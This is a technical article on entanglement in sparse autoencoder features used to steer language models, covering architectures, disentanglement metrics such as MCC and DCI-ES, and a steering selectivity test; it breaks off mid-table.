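# Feature entanglement in sparse autoencoders used for activation steering

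## Sparse autoencoders and how their features are used for steering

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites that activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept that people can name, such as past tense or positive sentiment. Researchers use the features to read what a model represents and to steer its output. For example, if a feature tracks positive sentiment, raising its value while the model runs should make the output more positive.

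Steering with a feature often changes more than the intended concept. Raising a sentiment feature, for example, may also change the output's tense or shift its subject. Researchers call this entanglement, a word with two senses, and a feature can be entangled in one sense without the other. It is entangled in representation if it is active for several concepts, and entangled in effect if steering it changes several concepts.

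### Activations, directions and concepts

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. The model holds a vector, a list of numbers, for every token, and a stack of layers changes this vector. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer contains an attention component, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes it as a direct path from the input layer to the output layer, which the layers read from and write to. For SAEs, an activation is the state of this vector at one layer and one token. The vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

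Most work on SAEs assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, write an activation $x$ as

$$x = \sum_{p} \alpha_p h_p + \text{residual},$$

where $h_p$ is the direction of concept $p$ and $\alpha_p$ is the strength of that concept on the current token. Most of the $\alpha_p$ are zero, since a single token involves few concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the token "Canada" as an illustration: its activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". If the hypothesis holds, adding more of a direction to the activation adds more of the concept, and steering amounts to vector addition.

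### Why researchers turned from neurons to SAEs

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argues against the simpler plan of reading the model's neurons, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. A neuron here is a hidden unit of an MLP that outputs a single number. The standard example is a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

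The usual explanation is superposition. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ exactly perpendicular directions, but for many more if the angles can be slightly off. Nearly perpendicular directions interfere a little, but only when their concepts are active together, which is uncommon because few concepts are active per token. A model can therefore represent more concepts than it has neurons, but individual neurons then take part in several concepts. An SAE is meant to separate these concepts again. It represents each activation using many more features than the activation has dimensions, and training pushes most of those features to zero for any one activation.

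Several researchers now dispute how mixed neurons are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes the messiness of Inception v1's late layers to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools. Much of the remaining mixture, Cammarata argues, develops in small, sensible steps. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what a reader counts as one job, and presents the thesis as a working hypothesis.

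A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives the claim more experimental support. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-layer neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single kind of computational role or one that far outweighed the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

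*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship program, examines what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, even though it has a single effect on the output. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's because it doesn't rule out a neuron contributing different concepts on different occasions.

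In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. So even if each neuron is readable, an explanation of a single prediction may get longer as models grow.

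The dispute weakens the original argument for building SAEs. It has less bearing on the features of existing SAEs, because most steering experiments use SAEs trained on the residual stream, where the outputs of thousands of neurons from many layers are already added together. Steering also doesn't require an SAE. A neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that such vectors steer behavior about as well as trained methods do.

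### ReLU and top-k SAEs

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation into feature values, and a decoder, which turns the feature values back into an approximate activation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the ReLU version as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

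Here $x$ is the activation, with $d$ entries, and $z$ holds the values of $n$ features, with $n$ usually much larger than $d$. The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from $x$ and takes the dot product of the result with each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$. It then adds $b_{\text{enc}}$ to get one number per feature, the pre-activation. The ReLU function sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The decoder multiplies each feature value by that feature's column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder direction, and sums the products to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

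Each feature thus has two vectors, and steering uses the one in the decoder. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, this vector is the more natural representation of what a feature adds because the decoder generates the output. The encoder's task is detection, and weights that detect a signal well may also reflect other things in the data, such as noise that they need to cancel.

Training the ReLU SAE minimizes

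$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the sum of the feature values, is a penalty that pushes features toward zero with a strength the researcher sets through $\lambda$. Gao and colleagues point out that this penalty shrinks every positive value, even those that were already correct.

Top-k SAEs avoid the penalty. Their encoder keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets all others to zero:

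$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 .$$

The decoder stays the same. Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU in their code in case one of the $k$ largest numbers is negative, but this almost never happens for reasonable values of $k$. At equal sparsity, their top-k SAEs reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs, and the gap widened as the SAEs grew.

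Suppose an SAE has only five features, and its encoder produces the pre-activations 2.0, −0.5, 0.8, 0.3 and 1.1 for some token.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | |
| After ReLU | 2.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 4 |
| After top-2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 2 |

Under ReLU the feature values sum to 4.2, so the penalty is $4.2\lambda$, and training can lower it by shrinking any of the four active features. Top-2 does not push feature values down in this way, but it makes the features depend on one another. If the pre-activation of feature 3 rose from 0.8 to 1.2, only feature 3 would change under ReLU, whereas top-2 would switch feature 3 on and feature 5 off. This difference affects which concepts a feature can capture.

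Three other architectures appear in steering studies. A JumpReLU SAE gives each feature a threshold and sets values below it to zero, leaving larger values unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5 for every feature, the example would keep 2.0, 0.8 and 1.1. Its training penalty applies to the number of active features, not the sum of their values. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest $b \times k$ values across a batch of $b$ tokens, so one token may use more than $k$ features and another fewer. After training, researchers replace this rule with a single JumpReLU threshold, so the SAE no longer needs a batch. A Gated SAE computes whether a feature is active separately from how large its value is, and the sparsity penalty applies only to the first computation.

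### Sparsity, width and reconstruction

The L0 of a trained SAE is the average number of features active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Researchers set L0 directly in a top-k SAE by choosing $k$, and indirectly in a ReLU SAE by adjusting $\lambda$ until the SAE is sparse enough. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a badly chosen L0 makes features mix concepts.

Dictionary width is the total number of features, $n$. Widths range from a few thousand to tens of millions. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations, and they cite an earlier SAE with 34 million. Some features stop activating during training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this happened to up to 90% of features without countermeasures.

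Variance explained measures reconstruction. It compares the squared error of the SAE with the error of a baseline that always predicts the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}.$$

An SAE's reconstruction score is 100% if it reproduces the activations perfectly and 0% if it does no better than predicting their average. A high score does not show that the features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation without revealing any structure.

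Explained variance and L0, the number of features active at once, also need to be read together. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, trained ReLU and top-k SAEs on the same sentences. For Gemma-2-2B, their ReLU SAEs explained about 99% of the variance, but roughly half of all features were active, which is hardly sparse. Their top-k SAEs, with $k = 128$, had 0.6% of features active and explained between 73% and 78% of the variance. If the two kinds of SAE steer differently in this setting, the cause could be the activation rule or the large gap in L0.

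### Two ways to steer

The more direct operation adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction $d_f$ to the activation and lets the model continue from there:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_f .$$

Duan (2026) steers this way in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, with $\alpha = 1$ at the last token of each context.

The alternative is clamping, which sets the feature to a chosen value $c$. The researcher encodes the activation, replaces the feature's value $z_f$ by $c$, and decodes. The decoded vector lacks whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the researcher also computes the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$ before the change and adds it back afterwards:

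$$x' = \hat{x}(z \text{ with } z_f = c) + e .$$

Without the error term $e$, the model would behave differently even with no steering, when $c$ equals the old value. In the Gemma-2-2B top-k SAEs of Mueller and colleagues, the activation at that layer would lose more than a fifth of its variance, and an observer could not tell the effect of the lost variance from the effect of the feature. Adding the error back avoids this problem, but it also leaves in place any part of the target concept that the SAE missed.

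Because the decoder is linear, the formula for clamping simplifies. All terms except the one for feature $f$ cancel, which leaves

$$x' = x + (c - z_f)\, d_f .$$

Clamping with the error restored therefore adds a multiple of the same decoder direction, but the size and sign of that multiple can vary from token to token. If $c = 1.5$, clamping subtracts $0.5\,d_f$ on a token where the feature's activation was 2.0 and adds $1.5\,d_f$ on a token where it was zero. Duan prefers a fixed addition because it pushes in the same direction in every context. Mueller and colleagues clamp to five times the feature's largest value on the training data, so the change is positive in practically every case.

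Steering strengths vary widely between studies. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp the feature on all tokens and try values from 100 to 575, choosing the best for each feature. The same $\alpha$ can also produce steering vectors of different sizes, because decoder directions can differ in length. Among the 300 features that Duan sampled from each SAE, the lengths were the same in three of the four models, but in Llama-3.1-8B their standard deviation was about a quarter of the mean. Differences in steering strength may partly explain why a side effect is weak in one study and strong in another.

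### Models and public SAE collections

Most experiments on entanglement use a few open models that are small by 2026 standards and for which other researchers have already released SAEs.

| Model | Developer | Public SAEs | Activation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | EleutherAI | SAEs by Samuel Marks and colleagues | ReLU |
| GPT-2 small | OpenAI | The release "gpt2-small-res-jb" | ReLU |
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B | Google | Gemma Scope | JumpReLU |
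| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | Llama Scope | Top-k |

The number in most of the model names is the parameter count, which ranges from 70 million to 9 billion. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope are large collections of SAEs that cover many layers and more than one width. Duan, for example, uses Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 features and compares Llama Scope SAEs with 32,000 and 128,000 features.

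Each activation rule in the table comes with its own models, so comparing Gemma Scope with Llama Scope changes both the language model and the type of SAE. Duan therefore treats each pairing as one setting and draws no conclusion about which type of SAE is better. To separate the two effects, researchers have to train their own SAEs on a fixed model. Mueller and colleagues did so on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using 382,459 sentences generated from a grammar so that the voice, tense, sentiment and domain of each were known. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) covers more architectures, with 90 SAEs trained for the study on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B. These SAEs all have about 16,000 features and use ReLU, top-k, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Gated designs at six levels of L0 from about 50 to about 820.

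## What counts as entanglement, and how it is measured without steering

Entanglement in representation and entanglement in effect are both easy to confuse with feature splitting, in which several features each cover only part of one concept. Researchers can detect splitting and entanglement in representation by running labeled text through a model and recording which features are active, but they can detect entanglement in effect only by intervening.

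### Mixed features, split concepts and side effects

A feature that is active on past-tense sentences and also on passive ones is entangled in representation, because an observer can't tell from its activation which of the two concepts a sentence contains. Training can produce such features when two concepts often occur together, because an SAE can keep fewer features active by using one composite feature for the pair. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) attributes this tendency to the pressure for sparsity.

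The same paper illustrates splitting with a feature for punctuation marks, which may break up into separate features for commas, periods and question marks. Each of the three is clean, but no single feature is left for steering punctuation as a whole. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as a change between two SAEs, where a broad feature in the smaller one becomes several specific features in the larger. Researchers also use the term within a single SAE. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a case in GPT-2 small where at least ten features share one yes-or-no attribute of position. Each is active on a small set of prompts with no evident theme, and the sets barely overlap. Splitting differs from absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on part of its own concept.

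Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) found examples of entanglement in effect when it tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet on questions about social bias and politics. One feature was active in discussions of gender bias. Moving its steering factor from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10%, but also raised its age bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active where age bias comes up. Steering with a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration raised it by only 3.9%. Anthropic had labeled the features by the texts that activate them, and neither side effect was apparent from those labels.

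### The mean correlation coefficient

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) comes from research that tries to recover the hidden factors behind a data set, where it is the most common score. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, found it in 25 of 62 papers from 2020 to 2025.

Let $z_i$ be the value of feature $i$, and let $y_j$ be 1 if a sentence contains concept $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Mueller and colleagues first look for the feature whose values correlate most strongly with each concept on the training sentences. They then measure the correlation of that feature on separate test sentences and average over the $m$ concepts:

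$$f(j) = \arg\max_i \big|\rho_{\text{train}}(z_i, y_j)\big|, \qquad \text{MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \rho_{\text{test}}\big(z_{f(j)}, y_j\big).$$

Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation. A concept with more than two values, such as sentiment, gets one yes-or-no label per value. The correlations for those labels are averaged first so that sentiment, which has three values, doesn't count three times.

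Joshi and colleagues study a version that matches features to concepts one to one, whereas the formula above lets two concepts share a feature. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, uses the same name for a measure of how closely an SAE's decoder directions match the true directions in artificial data.

The MCC falls both when features mix concepts and when concepts split across features, so the cause can't be identified from a low value alone. Suppose a concept occurs in half of all sentences. A feature that combines it in equal parts with an unrelated, equally common concept has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with the first concept. If two clean features instead split the concept's sentences equally and cover nothing else, each has a correlation of only 0.58. With ten such features, each correlation is 0.23. The mixed feature therefore scores higher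 than the clean ones.

### Disentanglement, completeness, informativeness and explicitness

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, propose scores that separate the two problems. The researcher uses a probe to predict every concept from the feature values, then works out how much each feature contributes to each prediction. These contributions form a table of importances $R_{ij}$, with one row per feature and one column per concept, and each column sums to 1.

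Disentanglement asks how many concepts a feature helps to predict. It turns row $i$ into shares and measures how concentrated they are:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{j'} R_{ij'}}, \qquad D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{m} P_{ij}\log_m P_{ij}.$$

The sum is the negative entropy of the shares. Because the logarithm has base $m$, the number of concepts, $D_i$ is 1 for a feature that matters for only one concept and 0 for a feature that matters equally for all of them.

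With four concepts, a feature whose shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has a base-4 entropy of about 0.12, so $D_i \approx 0.88$. A feature divided evenly between two concepts, with shares of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, has an entropy of 0.5, so $D_i = 0.5$. The score for the whole SAE is a weighted average, $D = \sum_i w_i D_i$ with $w_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j R_{ij}$, so features that predict nothing don't count.

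Completeness applies the same idea to the columns. It asks how many of the $n$ features it takes to predict a concept:

$$C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{ij}\log_n R_{ij}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} C_j.$$

In the small example below, feature 1 mixes two concepts, and features 2 and 3 split one.

| | Past tense | Passive voice | Positive sentiment | Science | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
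| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Completeness | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | |

Overall, $D$ is 0.75 and $C$ is 0.875. The mixing lowers only $D$, and the splitting lowers only $C$.

The base of the logarithm matters for real SAEs. If ten features out of 20,000 share a concept equally, $C_j$ is still about 0.77, and it falls to 0.5 only when roughly 140 features share the concept equally. A low completeness score in a wide SAE therefore means that the probe uses far more than a few features.

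Informativeness measures whether the features contain the concept. It is one minus the probe's prediction error, $I_j = 1 - \mathbb{E}[\ell(y_j, \hat{y}_j)]$, where $\hat{y}_j$ is the probe's prediction and $\ell$ is a loss. Mueller and colleagues use the probe's accuracy.

Explicitness measures how easily a probe can get at that information. The researcher trains a series of probes with increasing capacities $\kappa_1, \ldots, \kappa_T$, for example decision trees of growing depth, and plots the test loss of each. With $A_j$ as the area between this curve and the lowest loss it reaches,

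$$E_j = 1 - \frac{A_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(\kappa_T - \kappa_1)(\ell^{b}_j - \ell^{*}_j)},$$

where $\ell^b_j$ is the loss of a simple baseline and $\ell^*_j$ is the best possible loss, often zero. $E_j$ is 1 if the simplest probe already does as well as any other. It is 0 if the loss falls in a straight line from the baseline to the best value as capacity grows. The overall $I$ and $E$ are averages over concepts.

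A code can have high $I$ and $E$ even when concepts are completely mixed across its features. Eastwood and colleagues describe a code in which every feature contains the same amount of information about every concept. Its $D$ is 0, but a linear probe can undo the mixture perfectly. When $I$ and $E$ are both 1, it follows only that a linear map recovers the concepts from the features. When $D$ and $C$ are also 1, each feature matches one concept up to order and sign, at least if the probe is linear and the code has as many features as there are concepts.

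Larger codes also tend to score better. On images with seven known factors, Eastwood and colleagues found that an autoencoder with seven units had informativeness $I = 0.92$ and explicitness $E = 0.71$, while one with 500 units had $I = 1.0$ and $E = 0.93$. SAEs are very wide, so we should expect them to score high on both measures.

All these scores need labels for the concepts, as do several newer ones. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) describes two of the newer scores. One measures how well a feature's activations separate the concepts, and the other measures how concept classification changes when researchers add or remove features. The paper also proposes a score that works without labels. Such a score can cover unlabeled features, but it can't show whether a sentiment feature also encodes tense, because that question refers to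 two named concepts.

### A data set with known concepts

The sentences that Mueller and colleagues generated from a grammar form a training set of more than 382,000 and a test set of 1,007. Every sentence has four labels:

| Concept | Values |
|---|---|
| Voice | active, passive |
| Tense | present, past |
| Sentiment | positive, neutral, negative |
| Domain | news, science, fantasy, other |

"The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present-tense, positive and scientific. "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land" is active, past-tense, negative and from the fantasy domain.

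The concepts are independent by default. Mueller and colleagues make two of them correlate by sampling some combinations more often. In the main experiment, positive sentiment becomes more common among science sentences, while sentiment stays evenly distributed in the other domains. They set the correlation to values from 0 to 1 and train new SAEs at each level, with three random seeds. The concepts are always independent in the test sentences, so an SAE that has merged science with positive sentiment will do badly on sentences that have only one of them.

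The SAEs take activations from the middle layer of Pythia-70M or Gemma-2-2B as input. The study includes ReLU SAEs, top-k SAEs, SpADE, which activates features based on their distance from the input, and sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the differences between pairs of activations at the last layer. The comparisons include untrained SAEs with random weights, the model's own residual-stream entries, public SAEs trained on ordinary text, and supervised probes trained on the concept labels.

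This setup gives exact labels for several concepts at once, which ordinary text rarely does. But the sentences are short and formulaic, and cover only four concepts. A feature that seems to respond to only one of them could also respond to a fifth concept that the grammar never varies.

### Results on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

In both models, linear probes on the middle layer detected each of the four concepts almost perfectly, and each probe did no better than chance on the other three. Whatever the SAEs fail to recover about these concepts was therefore available in the activations.

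Supervised probes had the highest MCC by a wide margin. Among unsupervised methods, sparse shift autoencoders did best. Top-k SAEs were the best of the more conventional designs overall, but they did poorly on positive sentiment. The public SAEs did about as well as the best conventional SAEs trained on the generated sentences, although Mueller and colleagues had expected the generated data to help because so little varies in it. When they repeated the experiment with a correlation between past tense and passive voice, the public SAEs were far better at finding the past tense, especially in Gemma-2-2B.

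Probes and SpADE, which were among the more robust methods, kept a fairly steady MCC up to a correlation of 0.5 between concepts in the training data. Above that, most methods got worse, including the supervised probes, which dropped sharply from 0.9 onward in the tense-and-voice experiment. Sparse shift autoencoders held steady until the correlation reached 1. At that point nothing in the training data distinguishes the two concepts, so no method can be expected to separate them. In theory, a couple of examples in which one concept appears without the other would be enough, but the methods need many more in practice.

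The MCC was well below 1 even for uncorrelated training data, partly because every type of SAE split the concepts over many features, which gave relatively low completeness. The other three scores were high for every type. The SAEs contained all four concepts (informativeness), simple probes could read them (explicitness), and most features mattered for only one concept (disentanglement).

To see how many features a concept needs, Mueller and colleagues used k-sparse probes, which use at most $k$ features. They trained a probe on all features with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, kept the $k$ features with the largest weights, and trained a new probe on only those. For top-k SAEs, SpADE, sparse shift autoencoders and the public SAEs, the correlation with the labels rose until $k$ was around 10 and then began to level off. At that point, the probes had recovered most of the performance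 of a probe trained on the full activation. Even a concept as simple as tense therefore seems to need about ten features, although researchers commonly steer with one.

Estimates from other data are lower. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports an average of about 1.5 to 3 features per concept in measurements on Gemma Scope and in the benchmark suite SAEBench, which also rely on k-sparse probes. The gap may come from the choice of concepts, or from how much a feature must improve the result to be counted, so "about ten" is best treated as specific to these sentences and this stopping point.

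The ReLU SAEs that Mueller and colleagues trained behaved differently. Their curve had still not leveled off between 10 and 50 features, and at equal $k$ they were no better than the raw entries of the residual stream. Low sparsity is a likelier cause than the ReLU rule. On Pythia-70M, more than 40% of these SAEs' features were active on a typical input, compared with 2.4% for the top-k SAEs. With so many features active at once, each one can hold a small part of every concept. The public SAE for Pythia-70M also uses ReLU, but only about 0.2% of its features are active. Mueller and colleagues describe the Pythia curves as converging at around ten features too, and don't list this SAE as an exception. However, the public SAE was also trained on different text, which could account for some of the difference.

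### What the scores suggest about steering

From these results alone, one would predict that steering is selective but sometimes weak. High disentanglement means the top feature for positive sentiment predicts sentiment and hardly anything else, so raising it should leave tense, voice and domain unchanged. Low completeness means this feature is one of many for its concept, so raising it may fail to make some texts more positive. Before steering, Mueller and colleagues wrote down their prediction that failures would come from features that don't move their target concept rather than from features that move other concepts.

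Their steering experiments contradicted it, with effects on unrelated concepts in every type of SAE. In the revised version of the study they steer the same features that they select for the MCC, so the mismatch can't come from having measured one set of features and steered another. (The first version chose the steering features by their estimated influence on a probe at the final layer.)

The scores alone don't support the prediction. The MCC, $D$, $C$, $I$ and $E$ use only the concept labels and the feature values that the encoder produces, whereas steering adds a decoder direction to the activation. Shuffling a trained SAE's decoder directions among its features would leave all five scores unchanged, but the sentiment feature would then push the model in an unrelated direction. Real SAEs are not that badly mismatched, because training fits the encoder and decoder together. But even a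 decoder direction that suits its feature passes through all the later layers of the model, and a correlation measured at the middle layer doesn't measure what those layers do with it.

Similarly, *SwordBench* (2026), a comparison of methods for steering image representations, finds that standard measures of how well a method detects a concept are poor substitutes for measuring entanglement or collateral damage.

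### Where the scores go wrong

The scores can also be wrong about representation itself. Joshi and colleagues tested them on artificial codes whose structure they had built by hand, so any wrong score had to come from the metric. Several of their findings are relevant to the SAE results.

Correlated concepts inflate the MCC. If a feature's value is $y_1 + \varepsilon y_2$, where $y_1$ and $y_2$ have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, its correlation with $y_1$ is

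$$\frac{1 + \varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon\rho}}.$$

For an equal mixture ($\varepsilon = 1$) with $\rho = 0$, this value is the 0.71 from the earlier example. At $\rho = 0.9$ it rises to 0.97, although the feature is just as mixed. Mueller and colleagues avoid this error by testing on sentences with independent concepts, but studies that compute the MCC on ordinary text, where concepts correlate, are still subject to it.

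Chance can also inflate the MCC, because the best of many features will correlate with any label to some extent. Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise when there are half as many features as samples, and they advise against trusting the score when there are more than a tenth as many features as samples. Nearly every SAE would fail that rule, but the chance level can still be low. Their formula for it, with $n$ features and $N$ samples, is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n / N}$, which depends much more on $N$ than on $n$ and gives about 0.14 for 20,000 features and 1,000 sentences. The values they list for the formula correspond to only ten features, which means only 20 samples at the ratio where they report 0.83. The problem disappears when researchers choose the features on one set of sentences and score them on another, as Mueller and colleagues do.

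Disentanglement and completeness scores can be high even when most of the information is missing. A concept that no feature represents adds almost nothing to the importance table, so it barely affects the weighted averages. Joshi and colleagues prove that with enough data, both scores approach 1 for a code that represents some factors perfectly and omits the rest. They describe a case where disentanglement is perfect although nine of ten factors are lost, but in their simulations of missing factors, disentanglement declined as they removed more. Informativeness falls when factors are missing, and it was high in the SAE experiments, so this error is unlikely there.

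A more serious concern is that disentanglement scores can rise with the number of features alone. Joshi and colleagues built codes in which every unit was a linear mixture of all the factors. Disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the units were just as mixed. One plausible reason is that when there are many units, a probe can use a different few for each factor, which makes every unit look specialized. The top-k SAEs of Mueller and colleagues have more than a thousand features for each of the four concepts, far more than this test covered, so their high disentanglement is weaker evidence of clean features than it appears. For codes with more units than factors, Joshi and colleagues recommend using several metrics and comparing the result with a code that has one unit per factor.

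It is unclear how far the warning applies to SAEs. The artificial codes were dense, while SAE features are mostly zero, and the analysis doesn't cover factors with discrete values, such as the four concepts in the sentence data. The evidence for splitting is stronger, because the k-sparse probes show it without using the importance table.

Chanin's audit supports relying on probes of that kind. Chanin ran each of the main SAEBench tests five times on a single Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. The score for a version of k-sparse probing that uses 113 data sets varied by 0.2% of its average. Another test, targeted probe perturbation, is meant to detect whether features affect one concept in isolation. It sets the features most important for one probe to zero and compares the damage to that probe with the damage to others. Its score varied by 23% with 50 features removed, and with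 500 removed it got worse the longer an SAE trained. Even the best probing test did not reliably distinguish SAEs that differed in one setting.

A stable score can still be a poor sign of quality. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed either the feature directions or the activation patterns of SAEs at random values and then ran common evaluations. These partly random SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on sparse probing (0.69 vs. 0.72), interpretability (0.87 vs. 0.90) and causal editing (0.73 vs. 0.72). Evidently, a probe can score well using a wide set of features even when training has not found the directions that the model uses. A probing score is therefore evidence of what an SAE has learned only when it is compared with the score of a random SAE.

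## How selectively ReLU and top-k features steer

When Mueller and colleagues steered with their SAEs, the intended concept usually increased, but unrelated concepts also changed. Their test measures the size of these side effects relative to the intended effect.

Mueller and colleagues presented the study at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026. The steering test and the scores for top-k SAEs both changed between the first and revised versions, so it matters which version a number comes from.

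### The test, step by step

The four concepts in the sentence data have eleven values between them, and the test treats each value as a separate target. In the revised version it goes as follows:

1. For each value, choose the feature whose activation correlates most strongly with that value's label.
2. Encode the activation at the model's middle layer, and set the chosen feature to five times its largest value on the training data.
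3. Decode the result and add back the reconstruction error, so that the new feature value is the only change.
4. Let the model run on to its final layer, where four probes, one per concept, estimate the probability of each value.
5. Compare the log-odds of all eleven values with and without steering.

The log-odds of a value with probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Moving from 50% to 90% adds 2.2, and so does moving from 10% to 50%. Unlike a probability, log-odds have no upper limit, so they can still rise noticeably with further steering when the probe already gives the value a probability near 100%.

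Mueller and colleagues put the probes on the final layer because it better reflects what the model is about to write than the middle layer does. Each probe assigns probabilities that sum to 1 across the values of its concept. If steering makes positive sentiment more likely, neutral or negative sentiment must become less likely, so they don't count that drop as a side effect. If the features were perfectly selective, steering toward one value would raise its probability, lower the probabilities of the concept's other values, and leave the other three concepts unchanged.

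On ordinary sentences, each final-layer probe was accurate on its own concept and did no better than chance on the others. The four concepts are therefore separable at the final layer, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that the side effects more likely come from the features than from the probes. However, setting a feature to five times its maximum produces activations that no ordinary sentence produces, and the probes may be less reliable on them.

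### Selectivity and independence

Two scores summarize the eleven-by-eleven table of effects. Write $\Delta_{i\to j}$ for the change in $\log p(z_j)$, the log-probability of value $j$, when the model runs with the feature for value $i$ turned up. Let $C(i)$ be the set of values that belong to the same concept as $i$. Then

$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta_{i\to i}|}{\sum_{j\notin C(i)} |\Delta_{i\to j}|}, \qquad I_i = \frac{|\Delta_{i\to i}|}{\sum_{j\notin C(i)} |\Delta_{j\to i}|}.$$

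Selectivity, $S_i$, compares a feature's effect on its own value with all its effects on other concepts. Independence, $I_i$, compares that feature's effect on the value with the effects of other concepts' features on the same value.

An invented example with two concepts shows how they differ. Each row is a steered feature, and its entries are the changes that steering it causes.

| Steered feature | Past | Present | Passive | Active |
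|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | +4 | −4 | +1 | −1 |
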